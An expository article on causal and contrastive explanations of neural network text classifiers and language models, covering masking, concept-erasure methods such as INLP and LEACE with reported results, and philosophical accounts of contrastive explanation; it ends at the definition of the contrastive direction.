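# Causal and contrastive explanations of neural network decisions: when a factor matters only against a particular alternative

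## What is being explained: an output, its alternatives and the factors in the input

Causal and contrastive explanations both account for a single decision by a neural network. A causal explanation identifies the parts of the input that changed the model's prediction. A contrastive explanation identifies the parts that made the model produce this output rather than one particular alternative. Much of the work on the difference concerns text models, where the input is a passage and the output is a label or the next word.

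In fact-checking, users want to know how a model arrived at its answer so that they can decide whether to rely on it (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Someone who disputes a decision in a legal setting may want to point to words that the model wrongly ignored, and a developer may want to know whether a faulty model relied on the wrong part of the text or produced the wrong label from the right part (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*).

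### From text to label

A text classifier assigns a passage one label from a fixed list. Given a short biography, for instance, it might output the person's occupation. The computation has three steps. An encoder, nowadays usually a transformer network, turns the text into a vector *h*, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A final linear layer then multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which contains one row of weights for each class. This gives one raw score per class, the logit:

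*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h*

Here *w*ₖ is the row of *W* that belongs to class *k*. (Many classifiers also add a constant for each class, which makes no difference to what follows.) A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The last step is softmax, a function that turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

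Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 102, 101 and 100, about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Each class's probability therefore depends on how its logit compares with those of all the other classes. Suppose that a phrase in the text adds 1 to the first two logits and nothing to the third. The probability of the first class rises from 67 to 71 per cent, but its ratio to the probability of the second class stays at about 2.7 to 1.

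A language model ends in the same way, with its vocabulary in place of the list of classes. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers, treats classification and language modelling as the two most common uses of a network's final output, and its language model also ends with a softmax, this time over the next symbol in the text. The network produces one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) processed so far. As *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains, the model uses only the last of these vectors to predict the next token, multiplying it by a matrix to get one score for every word in the vocabulary. Designers often reuse the matrix that turned words into vectors at the start. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) writes the whole operation as softmax(*Wy*), which is the same formula as the classifier's, with *y* standing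 for the model's final vector.

The number of alternatives varies between models. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that chose among five medical occupations: psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician. A language model often chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and one choice can involve several decisions. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the sentence opening "Can you stop the dog from", which a model continues with "barking". The word "from" requires an "-ing" form, which rules out "bark" but not "crying" or "walking", so the reason the model avoided those two words must be elsewhere in the sentence.

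### A dentist rather than what?

The running example comes from Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. A classifier reads a short biography and predicts that the person is a dentist. The output being explained, here "dentist", is called the fact, and an alternative output it is compared with is called a foil. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, takes both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In this setting, the fact is usually the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct. If the person is really a surgeon, one can still ask why the model output "dentist".

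One can put at least three questions about this prediction.

The question "Why a dentist?" has no foil, so anything that moved the model towards "dentist" belongs in the answer. That may well include any mention of a medical center or of teeth in the biography.

The question "Why a dentist rather than an accountant?" is easier to answer. The mention of a medical center is a good answer by itself, since it suggests health care rather than bookkeeping. The mention of teeth would also be a good answer.

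Surgeons work in medical centers too, so the phrase supports both occupations and cannot explain the choice between them. The answer to "Why a dentist rather than a surgeon?" has to be something that fits a dentist but not a surgeon, such as a reference to dental care.

These are expectations about what a sensible reader would count as evidence. A particular model may have learned other associations from its training data. If most of the biographies containing "medical center" belonged to surgeons, the phrase could count against "dentist" in the third comparison while still counting for it in the second. Only measurements on the model can show which associations it has learned. The example shows only that the three questions can have three different answers.

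Everyday questions work similarly. Miller discusses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and the reply "Because she was hot". The reply is good if the foil is leaving the door closed, but poor if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. The person asking seldom states the foil, and the listener infers it from the wording, tone and situation. An implicit foil is an unstated alternative that an explanation uses for comparison.

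Most of the researchers Miller surveys hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he also discusses, disagree. They hold that some questions concern a plain fact, and that a proper answer traces an unbroken causal chain leading to that fact. In their account, people ask these questions out of curiosity and ask contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. On the majority view, the question "Why a dentist?" about the biography is incomplete until somebody supplies the alternative, whereas on Van Bouwel and Weber's view it is complete as it stands, and "medical center" may be part of a correct answer.

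### Factors, scores and interventions

A factor is anything in the input, or in the model's internal representation of it, that might have influenced the output and that a researcher can change. Some factors are particular words, called highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg define a highlight as a binary mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks each part of the input as important to the decision or not. Sun uses the term more broadly in her thesis, where the most common form of highlight explanation gives each token an importance score that can be any real number. This attribution score, which many papers call a "saliency score", estimates how much the factor contributed to the output.

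A known weakness of scores for single tokens is that they treat each part of a text as if it contributed separately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that much of the literature assumes this, and they decline to endorse the assumption. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it. The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, but a score for either one alone does not show this.

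Other factors are concepts, which are abstract and do not consist of particular words. For example, a biography can convey gender through a name, a pronoun or the mention of a women's college, and a model may respond to all of these in the same way. Marasović's slides for a talk, *Contrastive Explanations of NLP Models*, give another example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A model may be more likely to answer "follows" when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This overlap is a property of the two sentences together, not of any single word.

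To find out whether a factor matters, researchers intervene on it, which means they deliberately change it to see how the model's output responds. They can mask the words "medical center", for example, or erase the trace of a concept from *h*. The idea has a philosophical background in James Woodward's interventionism. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises his view, a causal explanation consists of claims about what would happen if somebody altered the state in question. This makes the explanation testable, because the claim that "medical center" helped to produce "dentist" implies a prediction about the model's output for the same biography without the phrase.

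Miller warns against confusing the altered biography with a foil, especially since some authors call both "counterfactual". Removing "medical center" from the biography changes the cause, whereas the foil, "surgeon" in place of "dentist", is a change to the effect. A researcher who removes the phrase and records only what happens to "dentist" has made an intervention without using a foil.

Researchers also use "contrastive" for a different kind of explanation, the smallest edit to the text that makes the model switch to the foil. For methods that search for such edits, Marasović treats "Why P and not Q?" as equivalent to "How would one change the answer from P to Q?". In one of her examples, a model answers that some visitors will travel "by train", and replacing the train station with a house within walking distance changes the answer to "on foot". Such an edit shows one way to get the other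 output, but it does not by itself measure how much each factor in the original text contributed to the choice, and that is the question on which the causal and contrastive views differ.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can fail by misdescribing the model or, separately, by making no sense to its reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and "plausible" if people find it convincing. Eberle and colleagues define both terms in ways that are easier to measure. For them, an explanation is faithful if it identifies the words the model relied on most, and plausible if those words largely match the ones people select when they justify the same label.

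If a classifier outputs "dentist" mainly because of the gender the biography conveys, an explanation that highlights the word "teeth" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

They also argue that human judgement cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, since a person who already understood the model would need no explanation. Showing that users perform better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing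 to do with how the model worked.

Strict faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters for contrastive explanations because their supporters claim both that these explanations describe a model's decision more precisely and that they resemble the way people explain things to each other. The first claim is about faithfulness and the second is closer to plausibility, so the two claims need separate evidence.

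### Three views and where they part

On the causal view, a factor explains an output if intervening on the factor changes the model's prediction of that output, and the explanation doesn't need a foil, meaning an alternative output. On the contrastive view, explaining an output (the fact) means saying why the model chose it rather than a given foil, so a factor that supports both equally explains nothing, even if its effect is large. On the third view, contrast is only a choice of what to measure, because any method that assigns scores for one logit can also assign them for the fact's logit minus the foil's.

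Yin and Neubig argue for contrastive explanations, but their procedure gives the third view some support. They applied three existing scoring methods to the difference between the model's output for the fact and its output for the foil, changing only the quantity that the methods measured.

Researchers disagree on four points. The first is whether naming a foil changes the ranking of factors in trained models, or whether the words that favour "dentist" in general are mostly the same words that favour it over "surgeon". The second is how to choose the foil. A researcher can try every alternative when there are five occupations, but must decide which comparisons are worth making when the alternatives are a whole vocabulary. The third is whether the answer should be a continuous score for every factor or a yes-or-no selection of the few that count. The fourth is whether people explain by contrast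 and expect others to do so. Miller concludes from the social sciences that they do, while Eberle and colleagues treat this as a claim that still needed testing on explanations of text classification.

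## The causal view: remove a factor and measure how the prediction changes

Under Woodward's interventionism, "medical center" helped to cause the output "dentist" if removing the phrase lowers the probability of "dentist". Jacovi and colleagues use this test to select the factors that caused a decision before they ask contrastive questions.

The test suits neural networks unusually well because a model can process the same biography twice, with and without the phrase, while everything else stays fixed. Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they have to estimate the missing outcome from other patients. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) similarly notes that researchers usually cannot observe counterfactual outcomes, but that here the causal system is the predictor itself.

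Because the test has no foil, it measures a factor's whole effect, including its effect on outputs the analyst did not consider. Suppose a classifier gives a biography probabilities of 0.7 for "dentist", 0.2 for "surgeon" and 0.1 for "accountant", and that masking "medical center" changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The phrase raised the probability of "dentist" by 0.2, mainly by making "accountant" less likely. An analyst who compared only "dentist" and "surgeon" would see the ratio between them rise from 3.5 to 5 when the phrase was masked, and might conclude that "medical center" counted against "dentist". *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) uses the same probabilities, without the occupations, to illustrate the causal concept effect, a measure that Goyal, Shalit and Kim had introduced in computer vision.

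The analyst can also influence the explanation by choosing the foil. Suppose a classifier responds to signs that the person is a woman by raising the probabilities of "nurse" and "psychologist" by the same proportion. If the analyst explains the output "nurse" with "psychologist" as the foil, gender will appear to have played no part. On the causal view, gender stays in the explanation whichever foil the analyst chooses.

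### What to measure

The simplest measure is the causal effect on the fact, which is the fact's probability before the intervention minus its probability afterwards. In the example this is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A negative value would mean that the phrase had been lowering the probability of "dentist".

Feder and colleagues count the changes in every class instead. Their measure for a single text, TRITE, adds up the absolute changes:

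|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6

(They describe it as an average over the classes, but their formula takes the sum.) They estimate TReATE, the "textual representation-based average treatment effect", as the mean of this figure over all the test texts. The name comes from the average treatment effect in medical trials, which is the difference in mean outcome between people who received a treatment and people who did not.

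The sum includes effects on outputs outside the question, but it doesn't show their direction. A value of 0.6 could also come from a phrase that had been making "dentist" less likely. Absolute changes never cancel out, so random variation between two runs raises the sum and makes very small effects look larger than they are.

### Masking words

A researcher intervenes on a highlight by replacing each of its tokens with a special mask token, running the model on the altered text and comparing the output with the model's output on the original text. The sentence keeps its length.

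The model must have been trained on text containing mask tokens. Otherwise, its output may change because the mask token is unfamiliar rather than because words are missing. Jacovi and colleagues therefore use RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict masked words in ordinary text, so that a masked biography resembles its training data. The match is unlikely to be perfect, since a classifier usually gets its final training on texts without masks.

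Masking one highlight at a time can also miss redundant causes. If a biography mentions both a medical center and a hospital, masking either one may leave the prediction unchanged, even though masking both would change it. The researcher can mask them together, but has to suspect the overlap first.

Concepts are harder to remove than individual words. Feder and colleagues point out that if a politician's name were deleted from an article, a classifier could probably still identify the politician from the rest of the text. Masking the name therefore measures the effect of the name and leaves most of the concept in place.

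### Erasing a concept from the representation

Researchers can instead remove the concept from *h*, the vector that the encoder passes to the final layer. The best-known method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender. For a concept with two values it works as follows:

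1. Collect the vectors *h* for many texts, each with a label for the concept, such as the gender of the person in the biography.
2. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier with a weight vector *v*, to predict the label from *h*.
3. Remove from every *h* the part that lies along *v*: *h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h* / *v* · *v*) *v*. The probe now gives every text the same score. If *v* pointed along the first coordinate, this step would simply set that coordinate to zero.
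4. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the information. If a concept has more than two values, the probe has one weight vector for each, and every round removes several directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on word vectors for the 7,500 most male-associated and the 7,500 most female-associated words in a large vocabulary. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds.

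In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this into a way to explain models. Earlier researchers had often taken a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the model used the information it detected. Elazar and colleagues argued that a probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, they erased it from the representations of BERT, an early transformer language model, and measured how well BERT could still predict words.

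Any damage to a representation may lower accuracy, so they added two controls. First, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this did as much harm as the targeted removal, they had no evidence that the model used the concept. Second, they gave the model back the correct labels for the concept and retrained its last step, to see whether the missing concept accounted for the drop in accuracy.

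When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94.12 per cent of the time. After researchers erased coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), accuracy fell to 61.92 per cent, compared with 89.65 per cent after random removal. Restoring the labels raised it to 97.26 per cent. Erasing phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy, although probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy and the end with 83 per cent. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. Six is a small number for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a model can carry information that its final step doesn't use.

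In a further test, with the target word hidden, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34. In the inspected sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". These results are what one would expect if the model had lost the information that the hidden word should be a function word.

### Editing the text by hand

The most direct intervention is to rewrite the text so that only one thing differs. For example, an annotator changes "A woman is walking towards her son" to "A man is walking towards his son", and the researcher runs the model on both sentences. The edited text is still ordinary language, and the test requires no change to the model's internals and no assumption about how the network represents gender.

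Feder and colleagues used such pairs as a standard for judging other methods. They used sentence templates to build a dataset in which switching a person's gender or race changed only the name and the pronouns. They then measured how much each switch changed the output of a classifier that assigned one of five mood states to the sentence.

They compared these true effects with estimates from two methods that need no edited text, INLP and their own CausaLM. CausaLM continues training a copy of BERT with two extra goals, to make it useless for predicting the concept under study and to keep it useful for predicting a "control concept" that might otherwise be lost too. They trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and took the difference between the outputs as the effect of the concept.

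When neither gender nor race was related to the label in the training data, the true effect of gender was 0.086. CausaLM estimated it at 0.125 and INLP at 0.313. The true effect of race was 0.014, which CausaLM estimated at 0.046 and INLP at 0.591, so INLP would have led a researcher to believe that race strongly influenced the classifier when it hardly mattered. With the most heavily biased training data, the true effect of race rose to 0.345. CausaLM estimated it at 0.332 and INLP at 0.650.

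CausaLM's figures are better, but they come from comparing two separately trained classifiers, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the concept. The second classifier is also not the model that needed explaining. Elazar and colleagues rejected this kind of retraining because they wanted to study the original model.

The dataset can also be used to estimate effects without intervening, but texts with many positive adjectives may differ from other texts in more than their adjectives. For example, a political writer's choice of adjectives may depend on which politician the article is about. For film and product reviews, Feder and colleagues compared the classifier's average output for texts with and without the concept, and obtained an effect of 0.01 for adjectives. Deleting the adjectives from each review gave 0.397. Part of this gap arises because the observational formula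 averages the outputs before taking absolute values, so shifts in opposite directions cancel, while the interventional formula takes the absolute value for each text first.

Hand-written edits are slow and expensive, and some are nearly impossible. Feder and colleagues could delete adjectives automatically, though this risked breaking some sentences, but they could not remove a review's topic without rewriting the review. In 2020 they judged that language models could not yet write realistic edited texts that kept everything else the same. That judgement reflects the models of the time, but changing only one thing is difficult whether a person or a model writes the edit.

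### Does erasure remove too much?

INLP overestimated the effects of gender and race, probably because it also removed other information. This is plausible given how much the original amnesic probing experiments removed. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation to erase dependency labels, which record each word's grammatical role in the sentence. BERT's accuracy fell to 7 per cent, but it also fell to 12 per cent when they removed 738 random directions instead.

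Later methods remove far less. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues proposed mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). It averages the representations of the texts in each group, then removes the direction between the two averages in a single step. When used to remove gender from word vectors, it blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

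Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved why so little is enough. No linear probe can beat a constant guess, by any of the convex losses normally used to train one, exactly when every group has the same average representation. A linear probe's average score for a group depends only on that group's average *h*. If biographies of women and of men have the same average, the probe does best to ignore *h* altogether. (It may still rank pairs of texts better than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.)

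Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

*h*′ = *h* − *A*⁺*QA*(*h* − *μ*)

The formula subtracts the overall mean *μ*, then applies *A*, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. *Q* keeps only the part that varies with the concept, *A*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the method subtracts the result from *h*. For a concept with two values, the method removes at most one direction.

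Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the concept partly detectable, whereas LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and caused its largest drop at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the biggest difference between targeted and random removal.

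*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports the fullest re-test, which repeated the whole procedure, including the controls, on three of the original six properties. INLP made 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE made 41, 45 and 12. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) in predicting visible words after each removal and after the same number of random projections. Before any removal, its accuracy was 94.12%.

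| Information removed | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

For dependency labels and fine parts of speech, INLP failed the control because random projections did more harm than the targeted ones. The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed it in all three cases. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the dependency labels, accuracy returned to about 97 per cent after either newer method and to 87 per cent after INLP.

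The newer erasure methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical information, but the effect they measure is much smaller. Elazar and colleagues reported a loss of 87 points when dependency labels were removed, while the loss with LEACE is about 7. The ranking also changes, because removing dependency labels did the most damage in the original experiment, but removing fine-grained parts of speech does the most with either newer method. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking properties by these figures because INLP removed a different number of directions for each. Researchers who rank concepts by causal effect therefore need to check that the ranking isn't an artifact of the erasure method.

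Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs on one kind of model and could not obtain the data for the other three properties. They also found that the older method, INLP, was still widely used, and that 125 papers since 2024 cited it without mentioning either alternative.

Newer erasure methods are also designed to preserve chosen information. SPLINCE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes alongside LEACE, removes linearly decodable information about a concept while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. CausaLM uses control concepts for a similar purpose. With both methods, the researcher must decide what is part of the concept and what is only correlated with it, and that decision can change the measured effect.

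### Does erasure remove too little?

All these linear methods leave some information about the concept in the vectors. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words to 49.3 per cent, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors, and it recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy.

Information in *h* that no linear map can read matters little at the last layer, because only a linear map separates *h* from the logits. But a concept may have affected the prediction earlier in the network. If the encoder used gender to resolve an ambiguous phrase, the resulting interpretation stays in *h* after the researcher erases gender. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat a null result as evidence about the final layer only.

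Elazar and colleagues also erased the concept at earlier layers. With the target word hidden, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle of the network, around layers 5 to 7. But later layers can undo the erasure. When the researchers removed coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers recovered them with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers are nonlinear and can use traces that a linear probe misses. They could also draw on the special tokens that BERT adds to a text, which the researchers had not altered.

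Belrose and colleagues addressed this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser for the first layer, passed the altered vectors on, fit the next eraser to the next layer's output, and so on through the last layer. INLP could not be used this way because its damage would build up until the model produced gibberish. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, so the choice of eraser again greatly changed the apparent effect.

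Some of the reported figures suggest that even scrubbing with LEACE does damage beyond removing part-of-speech information. The loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while a predictor that uses only word frequencies would have scored 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than one that ignores context.

Nonlinear erasure would be a more complete answer. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to decide how to move each vector. But erasers fitted against one type of nonlinear probe have not worked well against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

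Erasure can also be incomplete within a single class. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses. They therefore trained each probe on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession. Belrose and colleagues erased gender across the whole set. The average gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors.

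### Deleting a factor or replacing it

Deleting gender from a biography and changing it from female to male are different interventions. *MidSteer* (2026), a study of methods for steering generative models, describes the difference using the covariance between a model's representation and a concept, which measures how much they vary together. Erasing the concept brings this covariance to zero, so the representation no longer linearly indicates the person's gender. Switching the concept reverses the covariance's sign, so the representation indicates the opposite gender.

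Deleting a concept and replacing it can have different effects. If telling the model that someone is a woman raises its score for "nurse", and telling it that someone is a man lowers the score by the same amount, then deleting gender changes the score half as much as switching it. In their tests on gender and race, Feder and colleagues measured the true effect by switching the concept but estimated it by removing the concept. Their test on adjectives used deletion for both, and the estimate of 0.385 was very close to the true effect of 0.397.

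The right intervention depends on what someone wants to know. A woman who suspects that a model treated her unfairly will want to know what it would have output for a man with the same biography. A developer deciding whether to hide gender from the model needs to know how deleting gender changes the output. The causal view doesn't require an alternative output, but the researcher still has to choose how to change the factor. Replacing "medical center" with "law firm" may well give a different result from masking it.

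## The contrastive view: find what separates the output from one alternative

The causal view includes every factor that changed the prediction, and the list can be very long. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, so the history of the crash also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Nobody could give all of it, so people who ask "why" need to indicate which part they want, and one way to do that is to name an alternative.

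A classifier's prediction has a much shorter history, but it still involves too many factors to include in an explanation. A biography of 100 words contains 5,050 unbroken stretches of text, from single words up to the whole passage, and masking almost any of them will change the probability of "dentist" a little. On the contrastive view, the foil determines which of these changes belong in the explanation.

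### What naming an alternative rules out

Alan Garfinkel, one of the first philosophers to argue for this view, illustrated it with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but it doesn't address why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, which is what the priest wanted to know.

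Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, included alternatives in the definition of a why-question. The question's topic is the thing to be explained, and its contrast class is the set containing the topic and its alternatives. A third component, the relevance relation, determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Eve's offer of an apple is relevant to why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but an explanation of why he ate it rather than refusing it has to mention his motives.

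In a question about a classifier, the topic is the output "dentist", the contrast class might contain only "dentist" and "surgeon", and the relevance relation corresponds to the kind of factor under study. Jacovi and colleagues allow words, concepts and influential training examples as factors, but they experiment only with words and concepts. An answer that cites the word "teeth" and one that cites similar biographies in the training data can both be correct, because they give different kinds of reason for the same choice.

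Naming an alternative also separates causes from background conditions. In an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette. The fire needed both the cigarette and oxygen, but the barns that didn't burn had oxygen too, so only the cigarette explains why this barn burned and the others didn't.

Miller gives the example of explaining why a bird in a picture is a crow rather than a magpie. A full account of why it is a crow could mention its feathers, wings, beak and black colouring. Magpies also have feathers, wings, beaks and a good deal of black, so none of these would help someone who had expected a magpie. The useful difference is that magpies have large white patches and this bird has none. If the alternative were a bat, the feathers and beak would belong in the answer.

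In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a company hires an applicant. A complete causal account would include the fact that she applied. They argue that her application doesn't help explain why the company hired her rather than not hiring her, because she would have applied in either case. Her degree doesn't help either when the foil is another applicant with the same degree. The first claim depends on what "not hiring her" means, which the foil leaves open even though it seems precise. If it means turning her down, the application is common to both outcomes. But a company also doesn't hire people who never apply, and on that reading her application does help explain why she was hired.

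These examples don't require every why-question to be contrastive. Lewis also recognises plain why-questions, and treats contrast as a way to ask for a particular part of the causal history. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* discusses a compatibilist position that treats the dispute over whether all explanations are contrastive as merely linguistic. In practice, someone explaining a classifier has to decide what to report once a user has named a foil, and philosophers have proposed different rules for that.

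### The difference condition

Lewis's rule is to leave out any information that would also have applied if the alternative had happened. He once visited Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University had invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of the others, so it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne. For the same reason, "medical center" doesn't explain "dentist rather than surgeon".

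Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that this rule counts too many causes as explanations. Suppose that Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still satisfies the rule, since it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash. Applying the rule to invitations in general, instead of this particular one, would exclude too much. If Lewis only goes where people invite him, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the rule would exclude the Monash invitation even if Oxford had sent none.

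Lipton's alternative is the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning the actual events that ended without Q. The Monash invitation meets this condition if Oxford sent no invitation, but not if it did. Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where something happened with a similar case where it didn't and looks for the cause among the differences.

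The condition works best when there are two real cases to compare. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late consequence of syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains the difference. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but doesn't explain why he developed it and Jones did not. Similarly, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than other countries with the same drought. The Indian government's failure to store enough food may explain the difference between countries.

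Lipton calls the condition too simple as it stands and lists several problems he hasn't solved, one of which applies directly to classifiers. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. But there is only one thermometer and one change of temperature, so there is no second case in which a corresponding cause could be missing. Likewise, when a model processes a biography and outputs "dentist", there is no separate case in which it processed the same text and failed to output "surgeon".

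Another unsolved problem is how to handle several differences when some favour the output and others favour the alternative. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate their paper with a biography of someone who specialises in "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery". Presumably "oral" favours "dentist" and "surgery" favours "surgeon". It is unclear whether "surgery" is a counterpart of "oral" in the way that the Oxford invitation was a counterpart of the Monash one. If it is, the difference condition rules out "oral" as an explanation, even though the model may have given "oral" much more weight than "surgery".

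### A foil or a second real case

A contrastive question can compare the model's output with a hypothetical alternative or with its actual output in another case. If we ask why the model output "dentist" rather than "surgeon" for a biography, the alternative is hypothetical, because the model never output "surgeon" for that text. If we ask why it output "dentist" for one biography but "surgeon" for another, both outputs are real. Following Miller, Jacovi and colleagues call the hypothetical alternative a foil and the real one a surrogate, and they study only foils.

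A researcher can answer the question about a foil by changing one biography and looking at two of the model's scores. The question about a surrogate requires comparing two biographies, which may differ in length, style and the person's gender as well as in medical vocabulary. Many of those differences may have had no effect on either output. But the difference condition is easier to apply to a surrogate, because the researcher can check whether the second biography contains a counterpart to the word "teeth".

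In Lipton's account, people also often bring a second case into a question as a surrogate. He argues that someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis is often interested only in Smith, and wants to know what would have been different earlier if Smith had not developed it. That question is hard to answer directly because Smith might have escaped the disease in many ways, so Jones's actual history stands in for the one Smith might have had.

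Naming an alternative helps in two ways, which Lipton calls focusing and fixing. It focuses the question by replacing "any other result" with one particular result. A runner can lose a race in many ways, but there are fewer ways to lose it to one named rival. Comparing the case with a second real one also fixes part of the past, because it holds constant whatever the two cases share, even if the person asking doesn't know what that is. For a classifier, a foil such as "surgeon" focuses the question, and pairing the biography with a similar one that the model labelled "surgeon" would also fix much of the text.

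Lipton thinks a contrastive explanation is useful even to someone who has a complete explanation. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner has a full list of the conditions that, by the laws of nature, lead to the smoke. The engine also needs many of these conditions to run, so removing one might stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to identify the part that needs repair. A developer who wants to know why a classifier output "dentist" for a surgeon's biography is in a similar position. Masking everything medical would lower the probability of "dentist", but it wouldn't help the model recognise a surgeon.

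### The contrastive direction

Jacovi and colleagues turned these ideas into a calculation on the classifier's last layer, where the model's preference for one output over another is a simple subtraction. With *h* as the representation of the text, the logit difference is

*z*_fact − *z*_foil = *w*_fact · *h* − *w*_foil · *h* = (*w*_fact − *w*_foil) · *h*

They call the vector in brackets the contrastive direction:

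*u* = *w*_fact − *w*_foil

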